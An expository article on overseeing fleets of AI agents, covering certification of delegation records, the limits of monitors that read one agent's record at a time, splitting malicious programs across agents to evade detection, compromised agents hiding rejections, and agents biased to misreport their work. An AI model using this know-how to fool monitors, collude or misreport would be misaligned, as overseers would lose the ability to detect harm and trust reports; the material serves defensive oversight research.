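Checking symmetry requires long certificates for a similar reason. Suppose the company has a main team and a backup team of 500 agents each, joined only by a link between their leaders, and the rule is that both teams have the same pattern of links. If the leaders had the same pair of certificates for two different patterns, someone could combine the main team from one with the backup team from the other. Every agent would still accept, but the teams would no longer match. So each pattern needs its own pair of certificates. Because 500 agents can form about 2^121,000 patterns, the two leaders' certificates must have about 121,000 bits between them.

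A less exact rule can require much smaller certificates. Certifying that all agents are within k links of each other takes large certificates, but certificates of order log n size are enough if the check only has to accept networks that meet this condition and reject those where some two agents are at least 2k links apart.

Certificates can also be smaller when nodes see further, just as an agent estimated its rewards more accurately when it looked κ links away. Feuilloley, Fraigniaud and colleagues proved in *Redundancy in Distributed Proofs* (2018) that if the nodes of a tree can see t links away, certificates for any property can shrink roughly in proportion to t. On a chain, the scheme keeps only two neighbouring certificates out of every t, because the nodes between one pair and the next can try every possible combination of the missing certificates. It then spreads the kept certificates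 over the nodes that have none.

More recent papers study which certificate sizes are possible. Bousquet, Feuilloley and Zeitoun (2025), in *Complexity landscape for local certification*, showed that in general networks with identity numbers, for every steady rate of growth between log n and n², some property needs certificates that grow at that rate. Simpler networks have gaps in the possible sizes. For example, in a ring of nodes without identity numbers, a property needs certificates either of a fixed size or of at least order log n. *Local Certification of Vertex and Edge Connectivity* (2026) shows that certifying that a network would stay connected after losing any k − 1 links takes at least order (log n)/k bits when k is 3 or more, so certificates of a fixed size are not enough for a growing fleet.

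### Wrong certificates and lone alarms

In the basic scheme, a single wrong certificate can cause a false alarm in a valid tree. This could happen often in a busy fleet. If an agent with 200 others below it moves down one level, 201 distances change, and some agents may reject until all the certificates are up to date.

*Distributed Local Verification using Proofs with(out) Errors* (Garncarek, Jurdziński and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that tolerates some wrong certificates. To allow for i errors, each node looks 2i + 1 links away and tries every way of correcting up to i certificates within that distance. It accepts if one of these corrections would satisfy all the nodes within 2i links. The method works for checking that a network has no cycles, provided that at most i certificates are wrong within 2i + 1 links of any node.

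Tolerating errors requires each agent to examine many others. If each of the company's agents delegates to at most three others, an agent must examine all those within three links of it in the tree, up to 52 agents, to tolerate one error. To tolerate two errors, it must examine up to 484. If 1% of certificates are wrong at random, a group of 53 agents has more than one wrong certificate about 10% of the time, so tolerating one error would often not be enough.

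A second paper by the same researchers, *Short Graph Sketches Suffice for Error-resilient Leader Verification in CONGEST* (2026), reduces the amount of information agents must exchange to check that a tree has exactly one root. They exchange summaries whose size depends on log n and the square of the number of errors, instead of descriptions of the whole neighbourhood. The paper also proves that no scheme can tolerate i errors if agents see only i links away, however large the certificates are.

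For one error, the proof uses a chain of seven agents with a root at both ends, which breaks the rule. The certificates are copied from a valid chain with one root, starting at both ends, so that they read c₀, c₁, c₂, c₃, c₂, c₁, c₀. Six of the agents see what they would see in a valid chain. The middle agent sees c₂ on both sides when one of them should be c₄, but the scheme has to tolerate one wrong certificate, so all seven agents accept.

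Too few alarms can also be a problem, because the basic guarantee is that at least one agent will reject, however badly the rule is broken. Feuilloley and Fraigniaud (2017), in *Error-Sensitive Proof-Labeling Schemes*, give an example that fits the delegation tree. In a chain of 1,000 agents, the first 500 trace their authority to the agent at one end and the other 500 to the agent at the other end. Correcting this requires changing the recorded delegator of at least 500 agents, but with suitable certificates only the two agents in the middle reject. A monitor that reads the verdicts of 100 random agents has a 19% chance of sampling at least one of those two.

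Feuilloley and Fraigniaud prove that the number of rejections grows in proportion to the number of wrong records if each agent lists its links in the tree without their direction. In the example, however, leaving out the direction works by making the fault smaller, since the two middle agents only have to add each other to their lists to correct it. The company can't leave out the direction because it has to know who authorised whom, so it should collect every agent's verdict instead of taking a sample.

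### Rules about what will happen next

Rules about future behaviour can be far harder to certify than present facts such as the delegation tree, even for very simple machines. In *The Hardness of Local Certification of Finite-State Dynamics*, Maldonado, Montealegre and Ríos-Wilson (2023) studied networks in which each node has a few possible states and repeatedly updates its state according to its neighbours' states. They asked how large certificates must be to prove that the network settles down within k steps from any starting state.

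With four states per node and k = 2, the certificates need at least on the order of n²/log n bits, nearly as much as a map of the entire network. Limiting each node to three links helps only when k is small. Even with this limit, the certificates need at least 2^(k/6) × 6/k bits, which is about 100 bits when k is 60 steps and more than 52,000 when k is 120.

Maldonado and colleagues describe earlier work on networks in which each node repeatedly adopts the majority opinion among its neighbours. Certifying which opinion will lead after a given number of steps can take order n bits, but order log n bits are enough if the number of nodes within a given distance of any node grows slowly with that distance.

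A company should therefore not expect a short certificate to prove that its agents will stop undoing each other's edits within two hours. The results describe worst cases, so a particular fleet may be easier to predict. But coding agents have far more than four states, and no one can write down their update rules. A limit on how many times agents may edit a file is much easier to check.

### Applying the method to AI agents

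These theorems are about networks in general, and applying them to fleets of AI agents is an inference. The inference holds only if the agents check honestly, the record of their links is complete, and someone can state the rule formally.

The records are often missing. *AIP* (2026), a proposal for verifying agents' identities, examines the two main protocols that agents use to call tools and work with other agents. When one agent delegates to another, neither protocol verifies the first agent's authority, limits what the second may do or records the delegation. The company would have to add these functions itself.

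Engineers have also proposed checks that don't depend on neighbours. *AgentCap* (2026) follows the whole chain of delegations from an agent back to the root, without relying on earlier results. At each step it checks the signature, whether the delegator has passed on more authority than it had, and whether anyone has revoked the permission. An agent ten delegations below the root therefore needs ten checks instead of one comparison with its delegator. However, the full check shows whether that particular agent has valid authority, which the agent's own acceptance under local certification does not. A company would do better to use the full check before sensitive actions and local certificates, if at all, to look for faults between those actions.

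Dishonest checkers are a serious problem because an attacker can choose certificates that only one agent will reject. In the loop of agents 12, 40 and 77, only agent 12 rejected. If agent 12 is compromised and stays silent, an overseer who treats silence as acceptance will conclude that the tree is valid. The overseer can detect crashed agents by requiring an explicit verdict from every agent, but a compromised agent 12 can still falsely report that it accepts.

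The company can make this harder by having delegators check their delegates as well. Agent 77, at distance 7, would then notice that agent 12 has distance 5 instead of 8. The loop would go unreported only if both agents colluded by hiding their rejections. *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) applies a similar idea to delegations between firms. If only the receiving firm authorises the record of a delegation, someone who steals its key can invent delegations from other firms. Requiring the delegating firm's consent as well prevents this.

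A simpler solution for a single owner is to have the workspace software do the checking. Comparing distances takes no judgement, so the owner has no reason to leave it to a language model that might be compromised. The overseer then relies on the software and the records instead of the agents' honesty.

No checker can make up for a channel missing from the record. Suppose agent 12 has a proper delegator, but agent 77 also gives it work through a note in a shared file that nobody records as a delegation. The recorded links form a valid tree and every agent accepts, even though the task is going round in a circle. A missing channel can also leave the recorded links split into two unconnected groups, each with its own root, so that no agent compares the two roots' numbers. Publishing the authorised root's number would fix the second problem, since each agent could compare its certificate with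 that number, but it would not fix the first.

The real structure may not be a tree either. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a system in which several agents can delegate to the same helper, and the helper keeps its access as long as at least one independent line of authority remains valid. The certificates can allow for this by replacing the distance with a level. An agent accepts only if its level is higher than those of all its delegators, and only the authorised root may have no delegator. At least one agent in any loop still rejects, because the levels cannot keep rising all the way round.

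*SentinelAgent* (2026), a system for checking delegation between AI agents in government, defines seven properties of a delegation chain. Six are deterministic, such as the rule that authority never grows as agents pass it on. The seventh, that each step preserves the original intent, is judged by a language model. The model initially caught 1.7% of malicious cases, and 88.3% after further training on 190 examples of government delegations. A company could certify that the agent that removed the permission check had authority to edit the login module, but someone would still need to judge whether removing the check was part of the job.

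## Detecting harm that no single agent's record shows

The company could confirm that every agent was authorised to do its work, find nothing wrong in any single agent's record, and still miss harm caused by how the agents' choices combine. A monitor can find such harm only if it examines several records together and can recognise the harmful combination.

### Two bits that are harmless apart

Suppose one agent records when customers' access to a service expires, and another agent cuts off access at those times. Each can use local time or universal time. Both choices are common, and neither is a mistake. But if the agents choose differently, customers lose access hours too early or too late.

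Write the two choices as bits, X₁ and X₂, and let Y be 1 if the bits differ, which is when harm occurs. If each agent chooses as if by tossing a fair coin, harm occurs half the time. An overseer who reads the first agent's record learns X₁, but the second agent is still equally likely to have matched it or not, so the probability of harm remains one half. In terms of mutual information,

I(X₁;Y) = 0, I(X₂;Y) = 0 and I(X₁,X₂;Y) = 1 bit.

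Neither record carries any information about the harm, while the pair settles it.

The example extends to k agents if harm occurs whenever an odd number of their bits are 1. Knowing k − 1 of the bits doesn't help predict harm, because the last bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the others are. If harm depends on all 1,000 agents in the fleet in this way, an overseer who has read 999 of their records knows no more about whether it occurred than one who has read none.

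This depends on the bits being perfectly balanced. If each of two agents chooses universal time 60% of the time, harm follows 40% of the time when the first agent chooses universal time and 60% when it chooses local time. One record then provides about 0.03 bits of information about the harm, or only about 0.001 bits with three such agents.

Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, call information synergistic if it is available only from several sources together, unique if only one source provides it, and redundant if several sources each provide it. Harm in a real fleet will usually involve a mixture of these. Suppose a leak occurs only if one agent removes a permission check and another makes the service public, and each does so independently half the time. Learning whether the leak occurred then provides 0.81 bits of information,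 and either agent's record alone provides 0.31 of those bits.

Researchers disagree about how much of the 0.81 bits to call synergistic. One measure sets redundancy equal to the smaller of the two agents' individual contributions and gives 0.5 bits. Another, which Riedl and Rosas work through for this case, counts only what someone could learn about the leak without learning anything about either agent's choice, and gives 0.31 bits. On either measure, single records help the overseer here, because the company can ignore every agent that left its permission checks in place, whereas it could not rule out any agent from its expiry time alone.

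### The cost of checking combinations

Among 1,000 agents there are 499,500 pairs, about 166 million triples and about 41 billion groups of four. At one second per check, a single machine would need about six days for the pairs and more than five years for the triples. False alarms are a bigger problem. A monitor that wrongly flags 1% of harmless pairs would raise about 5,000 false alarms in one pass. To average one false alarm per pass over the triples, it could wrongly flag no more than about six in every billion harmless triples.

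Checking only linked agents makes the search much smaller. The fleet's interaction graph has 4,000 links and at most 28,000 triples in which one agent is linked to both of the others. But the graph has to include links through shared files, because the agents that handle expiry times may never message each other.

If the company knows where the agents' work comes together, it can test the combined result instead of comparing records. A test that grants access for one minute and confirms that the access ends would catch the mismatch, whichever agent chose which format. But someone has to think of that test and run it before customers are affected.

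### A limit on monitors that read one record at a time

Hu and Wang (2026), in *When Local Monitors Miss Compositional Harm*, prove a limit on what any monitor can detect from a single record. It depends on how much the records of harmful and harmless work differ in the monitor's view. Let P(o) be the probability that harmful work produces the record o, and Q(o) the probability that harmless work does. The total variation distance between them is

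TV(P,Q) = Σ max(P(o) − Q(o), 0),

where the sum runs over all possible records. The distance is 0 if harmful and harmless work produce each record equally often, and 1 if no record could come from both.

A monitor's true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful cases it flags, and its false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless cases it flags. If the total variation distance is at most ε, then

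TPR − FPR ≤ ε.

To prove this, note that any monitor amounts to a rule that flags record o with some probability φ(o) between 0 and 1. Its true-positive rate is Σ φ(o)P(o) and its false-positive rate is Σ φ(o)Q(o), so the difference is

Σ φ(o)(P(o) − Q(o)).

Records that are more likely under harmless work cannot increase this sum. Every other record adds at most P(o) − Q(o), because φ(o) is at most 1. The sum is therefore at most the total variation distance.

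A more capable model or more training data can improve φ, but the limit does not depend on φ. If ε is 5% and the company accepts false alarms on 1% of harmless records, the best possible monitor catches 6% of harmful ones. In the two-bit example, ε is zero, so every monitor flags harmful and harmless records equally often.

Checking every record and raising an alarm if any looks bad helps only a little. Hu and Wang show that such a monitor detects at most K(α + ε) of the attacks, where K is the number of records and α is the false-positive rate on each. For three records with the figures above, this is at most 18%, with false alarms in up to 3% of harmless cases. Checking more records also brings the company closer to its limit on false alarms. If a monitor wrongly flags one harmless agent in 1,000, and its errors are independent, checking the whole fleet has a 63% chance of producing at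 least one false alarm.

The limit does not apply to a monitor that judges the records jointly, because that monitor has a different view with its own value of ε. The limit also does not show that real attacks achieve a small ε, and nobody can calculate ε for records as varied as agents' messages. Hu and Wang instead report AUROC, the probability that a monitor gives a randomly chosen harmful case a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. A high AUROC proves that the records differ, but an AUROC near 0.5 may only mean that the monitor is poor.

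### What monitors caught when they saw more

In Hu and Wang's main experiments, three agents each contribute part of a malicious program, and a final agent combines the parts and runs the program. The researchers kept the program the same and varied how much evidence of it remained in each part. They wanted this control because monitors can score well for irrelevant reasons. On R-Judge, a benchmark of agents' records, a classifier using only record length reached an AUROC of 0.940, but fell to chance once harmful and harmless records had matching lengths.

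Dividing an attack among agents was not enough to hide it when the parts contained suspicious traces. The detector that comes with AgentDojo, a public benchmark of attacks on tool-using agents, still scored between 0.82 and 0.84 in that case. The results changed when each part resembled ordinary work.

| What the monitor could see | AUROC |
|---|---|
| One record at a time | about 0.50 |
| All the records joined end to end | about 0.50 |
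| How the parts fit together | 1.000 |
| The combined text, after training only on harmless data | 0.874 |

The first three results come from AgentDojo. Joining the records gave the detector more text but did not show which parts belonged together. The view that scored 1.000 measured whether the parts could form a single object.

The figure of 0.874 comes from a separate test, and is impressive because the monitor had never seen an attack before. But it overstates how useful the monitor would be, since the monitor caught only a quarter of the attacks when false alarms were limited to 5%. The test also doesn't show that the evidence was missing from individual agents' records, because a simple check for code found it in every part.

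The monitor would do even worse in a company whose agents write software, because it worked by recognising the structure of code in the combined text. When Hu and Wang compared attacks with genuine code, its AUROC fell to 0.090, meaning that it rated the genuine code as more suspicious than the attack about nine times in ten. A stricter version scored 0.406 on a harmful instruction in ordinary language, which is also worse than chance (0.5).

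Hu and Wang then ran the attack from start to finish on four models, 50 times each. They compared a best-case monitor, which was given the family of encodings the attack used, with monitors that read single records or followed visible data paths.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded with no monitor or with these limited monitors | Attacks that succeeded with the best-case monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58% | 0% |
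| Qwen2.5 7B | 78% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 100% | 0% |

The limited monitors stopped nothing. The best-case monitor had no failures in 50 runs per model, but that many runs cannot rule out a failure rate of up to 7%. It also relies on knowing the encoding, which no real overseer can count on, and Hu and Wang present it as an upper limit on performance, not as a tool a company could simply install.

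Monitors that saw more but lacked that knowledge did little better. On Qwen2.5 14B, a monitor that saw all three parts blocked none of the 50 attacks, and neither did one that also tried standard decoders. A language model that searched for hidden content blocked six. It flagged 76% of the attacks as suspicious, but also 34% of the harmless cases, and its attempts to reconstruct a program distinguished attacks from harmless cases barely better than chance. The AgentDojo detector blocked ten when it could read the full record. On a second published attack, monitors without the decoded program blocked none of 50, while the best-case monitor blocked all of them.

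An overseer therefore needs a wider view when single records look harmless, but also needs to see the parts in a form that makes the harm recognisable. With the expiry times, someone who has both agents' records will still miss the problem if they don't know that the time format matters.

However, when Hu and Wang varied the number of parts in supplementary tests, the single-record monitor had an AUROC of zero for two, three and five parts. This means that every attack scored lower than every harmless case. Reversing the ranking would have separated them perfectly, so the records were easy to distinguish even though the monitor missed every attack. With ten parts, the same monitor caught 90% of attacks. Results for three parts may therefore be a poor guide to attacks spread over many agents. The experiments also cover only attacks that assemble code within a single episode, and do not include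 attackers who adapt fully to the monitor.

### Harmless groups that look the same

Another difficulty for a monitor that can see how agents' work fits together is that honest agents' work also fits together. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) analyses this problem for AI providers that want to detect customers who use many accounts to copy a model. Ordinary customers coordinate too, since a homework deadline can send hundreds of students to the same problems, and a company's scripts may send similar requests from several accounts.

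Suppose that in any week, with probability π, a harmless group appears whose activity is statistically identical to that of a harmful group. If a monitor may raise a false alarm in at most a share α of harmless weeks, it can detect the harmful group with probability at most α/π. A monitor that detects the harmful group with probability s must also flag the harmless one with probability s, which causes false alarms in at least a share πs of harmless weeks, so πs cannot exceed α.

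If a harmless double appears in 20% of weeks and the company accepts false alarms in 1% of weeks, it can detect at most 5% of harmful groups. To detect 90%, it would have to accept false alarms in at least 18% of weeks. This limit holds even if the monitor sees every account.

The paper also estimates how large a harmful group must be to stand out when its members pose as customers with a common kind of task. Among A accounts, of which a share q do that kind of task, the group needs more than about

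√(2Aq ln(1/α) / (w(1 − q)))

members for a monitor to detect it over w weeks. With 1,000 accounts, q = 10% and α = 1%, this comes to 32 members for one week and 16 for four weeks. With 10,000 accounts it rises to about 100 for one week. The monitor in this calculation sees what type of task each account does but not which accounts work together.

The company may know more about its own agents than a provider knows about its customers. If forty agents suddenly edit the login module, the pattern of edits could be the same whether they are carrying out a planned migration or spreading a fault. A delegation record would show whether they all received the task from the same authorised project. This may let the overseer tell the migration from the fault, which lowers π. Agents that deliberately imitate honest teamwork are harder to detect.

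### Following a task across several agents

Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, argue for joining agents' records by starting with the case of a single agent. When a user splits a harmful task into requests that each look harmless, a monitor has to follow the whole conversation to see where it is heading. If an orchestrator, an agent that assigns work to others, gives each request to a different agent, the monitor has to read all the agents' records together for the same reason. Reading each record separately would have the same limitation as reading a conversation one message at a time.

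One suggestion is to watch the orchestrator's record, because it contains every request the orchestrator sent. An overseer who controls all the agents can also merge their records in chronological order. If the agents have different owners, the overseer first has to get the missing records from those owners.

Pramod and colleagues did not test this proposal. Their benchmark has about 6,200 records of a single agent at work, and covers both split tasks and malicious instructions hidden in tool results. In the selected results below, the monitor is Google's Gemma 4 26B. For split tasks, the third column gives the share of harmful cases the monitor caught while flagging at most 10% of harmless ones.

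| What the monitor read and judged | AUROC, split tasks | Caught | AUROC, hidden instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The current message, judging the agent's action | 0.904 | 78% | 0.921 |
| The whole conversation, judging the intent of the tasks | 0.960 | 96% | 0.521 |
| The whole conversation, judging the agent's current action | 0.952 | 94% | 0.985 |
| Quotations that a first model selected from the conversation | 0.953 | 93% | 0.990 |

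The cumulative view helped with split tasks, but the monitor that saw only the current message already caught most of them, because an agent working through a harmful task often takes a step that looks bad by itself. On hidden instructions, the monitor that read everything and judged the tasks' intent performed close to chance. Asking it to judge the agent's action instead made far more difference than letting it see more.

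The benchmark also measures whether the first alarm comes in the useful window between the agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the harmful goal. On split tasks, even the best monitor managed this in only half the cases. Most of the other alarms came too early, often on preparatory steps that did no direct harm. When the agent refused to take what would have been its first harmful action, the monitors that judged actions still flagged between 28% and 48% of the conversations with most of the models tested. An overseer who merged 1,000 agents' records could therefore spend much of the day reviewing alarms about harm that the agents had refused to do.

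Merging records also greatly increases the amount of reading if the monitor rereads the whole record after every message. A record of 100 messages then takes 5,050 message readings. Ten such records take 50,500 if the monitor follows each agent separately, but 500,500 if it merges them. For the whole fleet, the total rises from about 5 million to 5 billion. Each message between agents also appears twice in a merged record, once as sent and once as received. The company would have to merge only related records, or have the monitor keep a running summary, which might omit a detail needed to detect the harm.

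Watching the orchestrator takes far fewer resources, but its record may lack the necessary detail. In a delegation tree several levels deep, that record shows what the orchestrator asked its direct delegates to do but may not show how they divided the work. Agents that affect each other through a shared file may have no common orchestrator.

These results come from synthetic records. One Gemma model wrote the agents' side of every conversation and simulated the tools' output. Language models labelled the message where harm began in the split tasks, but two models chose the same message in only 67.5% of the 40 records checked.

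### Measuring coordination at the level of the group

The monitors described so far look for particular kinds of harm. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) examines more generally whether a group of agents behaves in ways that its members' separate behaviour does not explain. Riedl had groups of ten agents play a guessing game. Each agent proposes a whole number, and the ten numbers must add up to a hidden target. The agents cannot communicate, don't know how many others are playing, and learn only whether the total was too high or too low. If they all react in the same way, the total swings back and forth past the target, so they do better if they react differently from one another.

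Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents under each of three conditions. In the first, agents received only the rules. In the second, they also received personas, with details such as an occupation and personality traits. In the third, they received personas and an instruction to think about what other agents might do.

He used three tests of group-level coordination:

- The pair test measures how much two agents' current guesses together reveal about their next guesses that neither reveals alone.
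- The whole-group test asks whether the group's current error predicts its next error better than the individual guesses do.
- The triple test measures how well three agents together predict the group's next error, and how much the third adds to the best pair.

For the whole-group test, let V be the group's current error, V′ its next error and Xᵢ agent i's current guess. The score is

I(V;V′) − Σ I(Xᵢ;V′).

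A positive score suggests that the group's behaviour contains information that no single agent provides. A negative score is inconclusive, because the formula subtracts information once for every agent that has it. Suppose the current error predicts two bits of the next one. Each of the ten agents has the first bit, and the second depends on whether an odd or even number of them guessed high. The score is then 2 − 10 = −8, even though the second bit is available only from the group as a whole.

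Such scores can also be positive by chance, particularly in short games. Riedl therefore compared them with scores from shuffled data. One shuffle mixed up which agent had made which guess, and another shifted the agents' guesses in time so they no longer lined up. He also corrected for trends that would appear without any coordination.

The pair test and the whole-group test both found group-level structure in all three conditions. In the triple test, three agents' guesses jointly predicted the group's next error only when the agents were instructed to think about others. Even then, the third agent's guesses added almost no predictive power beyond the best pair. In this game, an overseer who compared pairs would have found most of the coordination without checking triples.

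This structure did not raise success rates, which were similar across the three conditions. Neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted success, but groups with more of both did better. Riedl interprets this as a benefit of combining different roles with a shared aim. He found similar coordination in Llama 3.1 70B, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3, while the smaller Llama 3.1 8B mostly failed to stop the swings.

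An overseer could not yet use the whole-group test to judge a particular team. Only about 3.5% of the groups passed it individually at the 5% significance level, no more than chance would produce. The evidence became strong only when Riedl combined many groups. He also notes that the findings come from one task and that the pair test misses coordination among more than two agents. For example, the pair test would find nothing in a group of three whose harm depends on whether an odd number of their bits are 1.

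More thorough tests quickly become impractical as the number of agents grows. Ten agents that can each be in one of two states have 1,024 joint states, far more than a short game can sample properly. Riedl and Rosas consider a full breakdown into unique, redundant and synergistic information impractical for six or more sources. The result also depends on what the analyst treats as a part, which outcome the parts should predict and how far ahead. In the company's fleet, an analyst could find strong coordination within teams but none between them over an hour, then get a different answer over a day.

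None of these tests separates useful coordination from harmful coordination. Riedl and Rosas recommend changing something and measuring again to learn what causes a pattern, as Riedl did with his three sets of instructions. For example, the company could run copies of a team with and without a shared file and see whether the coordination disappears without the file. It would still have to examine what the agents produced together to find out whether any of it was harmful.

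## Getting truthful reports from agents with reasons to misreport

The agents often know what the overseer wants to know, so the overseer could just ask them. An agent produces about 50,000 words of records a day, or roughly 500,000 bits, but whether it skipped a security test that day is a single bit. Asking can replace reading the records only if the answers depend on the truth. If 10% of the 1,000 agents skipped a test but all 1,000 say they ran it, their answers contain no information, and an overseer who believes them is worse off than one who never asked.

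### The limit on unverified reports

Economists call a message cheap talk if sending it doesn't directly affect the sender's payoff, commits the sender to nothing and offers no proof. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out how much such a message can convey when the sender and receiver want somewhat different things.

Suppose an agent has finished a code change and knows how safe it is, measured by a number ω that is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The overseer reads the agent's report and chooses a, the share of the usual review to skip. The overseer wants a to equal ω, so its loss is (a − ω)². The agent wants to move on to its next task, so it wants a to equal ω + b, where b is its bias, and its loss is (a − ω − b)².

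Let b be 0.05. If the overseer believed exact reports, an agent with ω = 0.60 would report 0.65. If the overseer then subtracted 0.05 from every report, the agent would report 0.70, and so on. Only a vague report is stable, where the agent names one of a few intervals and the overseer acts on that interval's midpoint. The agent then has no reason to exaggerate, because moving up a whole interval would get it more than it wants.

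This condition determines how wide the intervals are. Take an agent whose ω lies exactly on the border t between an interval of width ℓ₁ and the next one up, of width ℓ₂. It must be indifferent between naming either, so the action it wants, t + b, must lie halfway between the midpoints t − ℓ₁/2 and t + ℓ₂/2. The halfway point is t + (ℓ₂ − ℓ₁)/4, which gives

ℓ₂ = ℓ₁ + 4b.

With b = 0.05, each interval is 0.2 wider than the one below it. There is room for three intervals between 0 and 1, but not four, which would take up at least 0 + 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.2.

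| Safety of the change | What the agent reports | Review the overseer skips |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.13 | Poor | 7% |
| 0.13 to 0.47 | Fair | 30% |
| 0.47 to 1 | Good | 73% |

Three possible messages can carry at most log₂ 3 bits, or about 1.6, and these carry 1.4 because they are not equally likely. A ten-page report would convey no more. Even so, the three-message report reduces the overseer's average squared error from 0.083 to 0.016. It is most precise when it goes against the agent's interest, because the message for unsafe changes covers the narrowest interval.

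A smaller bias allows more intervals. There can be at most seven at b = 0.01 and two at b = 0.12, and no report is useful once b reaches 0.25. Communication can fail even when the bias is small, because there is also an equilibrium in which the agent sends useless reports and the overseer ignores them, like the unread summaries in the earlier example. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"*, found errors in the original proof that intervals of this kind exist, but confirmed the theorem.

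### What language models do with a bias

In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) gave eight language models the sender's role in this game. They told each model ω, b and the payoffs, collected almost 40,000 messages, and used a statistical program to estimate ω from them.

The models revealed far more than the theory predicts. At b = 0.12, their messages conveyed on average 82% of the available information, compared with 18% for the theory's two intervals. The 82% average excludes Llama 3.3 70B, which broke the required format too often. The models mostly reported ω + b, the true number plus their bias, and it made little difference whether the instructions stressed honesty or the model's own payoff. An overseer who knows b can subtract it from such a report to recover the true number.

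However, this openness was also in the models' interest. The program had already learned to subtract the bias, so an exact report left the sender with a loss of only b². Naming an interval would have added the receiver's own error, raising the loss from 0.0025 to 0.018 for b = 0.05. Hasani Balyani and colleagues therefore say that their results don't show what models would do when vagueness benefits the sender. Some of the models are capable of such vagueness. When told how many intervals to use, Gemini 3.5 Flash named a correct one in at least 84% of its messages, while the four models without extended reasoning almost never did. However, models may have recalled the formula from their training data.

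The researchers nearly published the wrong result because their original program read "interval 7" as the number 7. It therefore classed a model that had stated the exact intervals as revealing very little. They found the error by checking the messages directly, which is a useful precaution for a company that uses software to summarise its agents' reports.

People don't follow the theory closely either. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) cites laboratory studies in which human senders reveal more than predicted, and receivers trust biased messages too much or discount them too heavily.

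### Evidence an agent can withhold but not forge

Reports become much more informative when agents can prove what they report. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately analysed this case in 1981. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* explains that agents in their models can withhold information but cannot lie.

Suppose the test server gives each change a signed safety score from 1 to 10, all equally likely, and the agent chooses whether to attach it. If every agent stayed silent, the overseer would assume the average, 5.5, so agents with a 6 or more would do better to show their scores. Once they do, the overseer can infer that a silent agent has a score between 1 and 5, or 3 on average, so agents with a 4 or 5 show theirs too. The silent agents now average 2, so those with a 3 show their scores, and then those with a 2 do the same. In the end only agents with a 1 stay silent, and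 the overseer knows every score without forcing anyone to disclose it.

This process is called unravelling. *Sequential Versus Simultaneous Disclosure* (Hu and Sobel, 2018) notes that with a single sender it requires strong assumptions about preferences. In the example, every agent must want its change to look as safe as possible. If an agent sometimes wants a low score, perhaps to avoid harder work, the overseer can't be sure what its silence means.

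Unravelling also fails if the overseer doesn't know whether the agent has a score. Suppose half of all changes never went through the test and are as safe on average as the others. An agent with a 4 can now stay silent and pass for one of these. The process stops when agents with scores of 1 to 4 are silent and the overseer values silence at about 4.6:

(0.5 × 5.5 + 0.2 × 2.5) / 0.7 ≈ 4.6.

An agent whose change scored 5 still gains by reporting the score, but one whose change scored 4 does not. About 29% of the agents that stay silent are hiding a bad score. The company can prevent this by recording which changes were tested, even without the results, because silence about a change known to have been tested again suggests a bad score.

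Proof that takes work has a similar effect. If attaching a score takes work worth two points to the agent, unravelling stops with scores of 1 to 5 still hidden. Silence then counts as a 3, so an agent that proves a 5 gains nothing, since 5 − 2 = 3. Here the agents with middling scores suffer as well as the overseer, because the work of distinguishing themselves from the worst isn't worth it to them.

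### Asking a second agent with a different bias

If agents can't prove their reports, asking a second agent may help. Hu and Sobel list having two senders with identical information as a sufficient condition for full disclosure through cheap talk.

Suppose a second agent also knows ω and will have to build on the change, so it wants the overseer to skip 0.05 less review than the overseer would prefer. The overseer asks the two agents separately, acts on their numbers if they match, and reviews the entire change if they differ. The author cannot gain by exaggerating, since that would trigger the full review it most wants to avoid. The second agent can gain by causing a disagreement only when ω is below 0.1, and a full review is then close to what the overseer would have ordered. The overseer therefore learns ω almost exactly, instead of getting only 1.4 bits.

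Agents that judge safety independently are unlikely to agree exactly. But if the overseer accepts differences of up to 0.1, the author can add its full bias of 0.05 without risk as long as the second agent's estimate is close to its own. The arrangement also fails if the two agents coordinate their answers.

A second reporter adds much less if it knows something different from the first. In *Decentralized Advice*, Feddersen and Gradwohl analyse senders who each hold one piece of information whose meaning depends on the others' pieces. In their model, cheap talk to a single receiver is uninformative, although it can be fully informative with several receivers. So a company that relies on conflicting interests to keep its agents honest should ask two agents that have seen the same work.

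### The revelation principle and what it hides

The revelation principle simplifies the search for good reporting rules. It states that for any procedure in which agents act in their own interest, another procedure achieves the same outcome by asking the agents for all their private information and giving them no reason to lie. The designer constructs this second procedure by working out how each agent would have acted in the original and promising to act that way on its behalf.

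For example, if the company let agents decide how much review to skip, an agent with ω = 0.60 would skip 0.65. In the honest version, the company asks for ω and promises to skip ω + 0.05, so the agent gets the 0.65 it wants by truthfully reporting 0.60. The overseer's squared error is at most 0.0025, less than a sixth of the error with three intervals.

All of this depends on the promise. Once the overseer has learned that ω is 0.60, it would prefer to skip 0.60. If agents expect this, they will exaggerate, and the overseer will again have only three intervals. The principle assumes that the designer can commit to a rule. Software that applies the rule automatically may be more credible than a manager who can override it.

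The principle also ignores the effort of reporting. Lahaie and Parkes (2008), in *On the Communication Requirements of Verifying the VCG Outcome*, write that it applies when incentives are the only concern, and that privacy often makes less direct procedures preferable. An agent may also have an enormous amount of private information to report. If it values every bundle of 20 files differently, it would have to report more than a million numbers, as in the allocation problem that Nisan and Segal studied.

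### How honesty raises the cost of communication

Rubinstein, Saxena and colleagues (2021), in *Exponential Communication Separations between Notions of Selfishness*, asked how many more bits a procedure needs once agents must want to follow it. They compared two standards:

- Under ex-post incentive compatibility (EPIC), each agent does best by following the procedure whatever the others' private information is, provided that they follow it too.
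- Under dominant-strategy incentive compatibility (DSIC), each agent does best by following the procedure whatever the others do, even if they act against their own interests.

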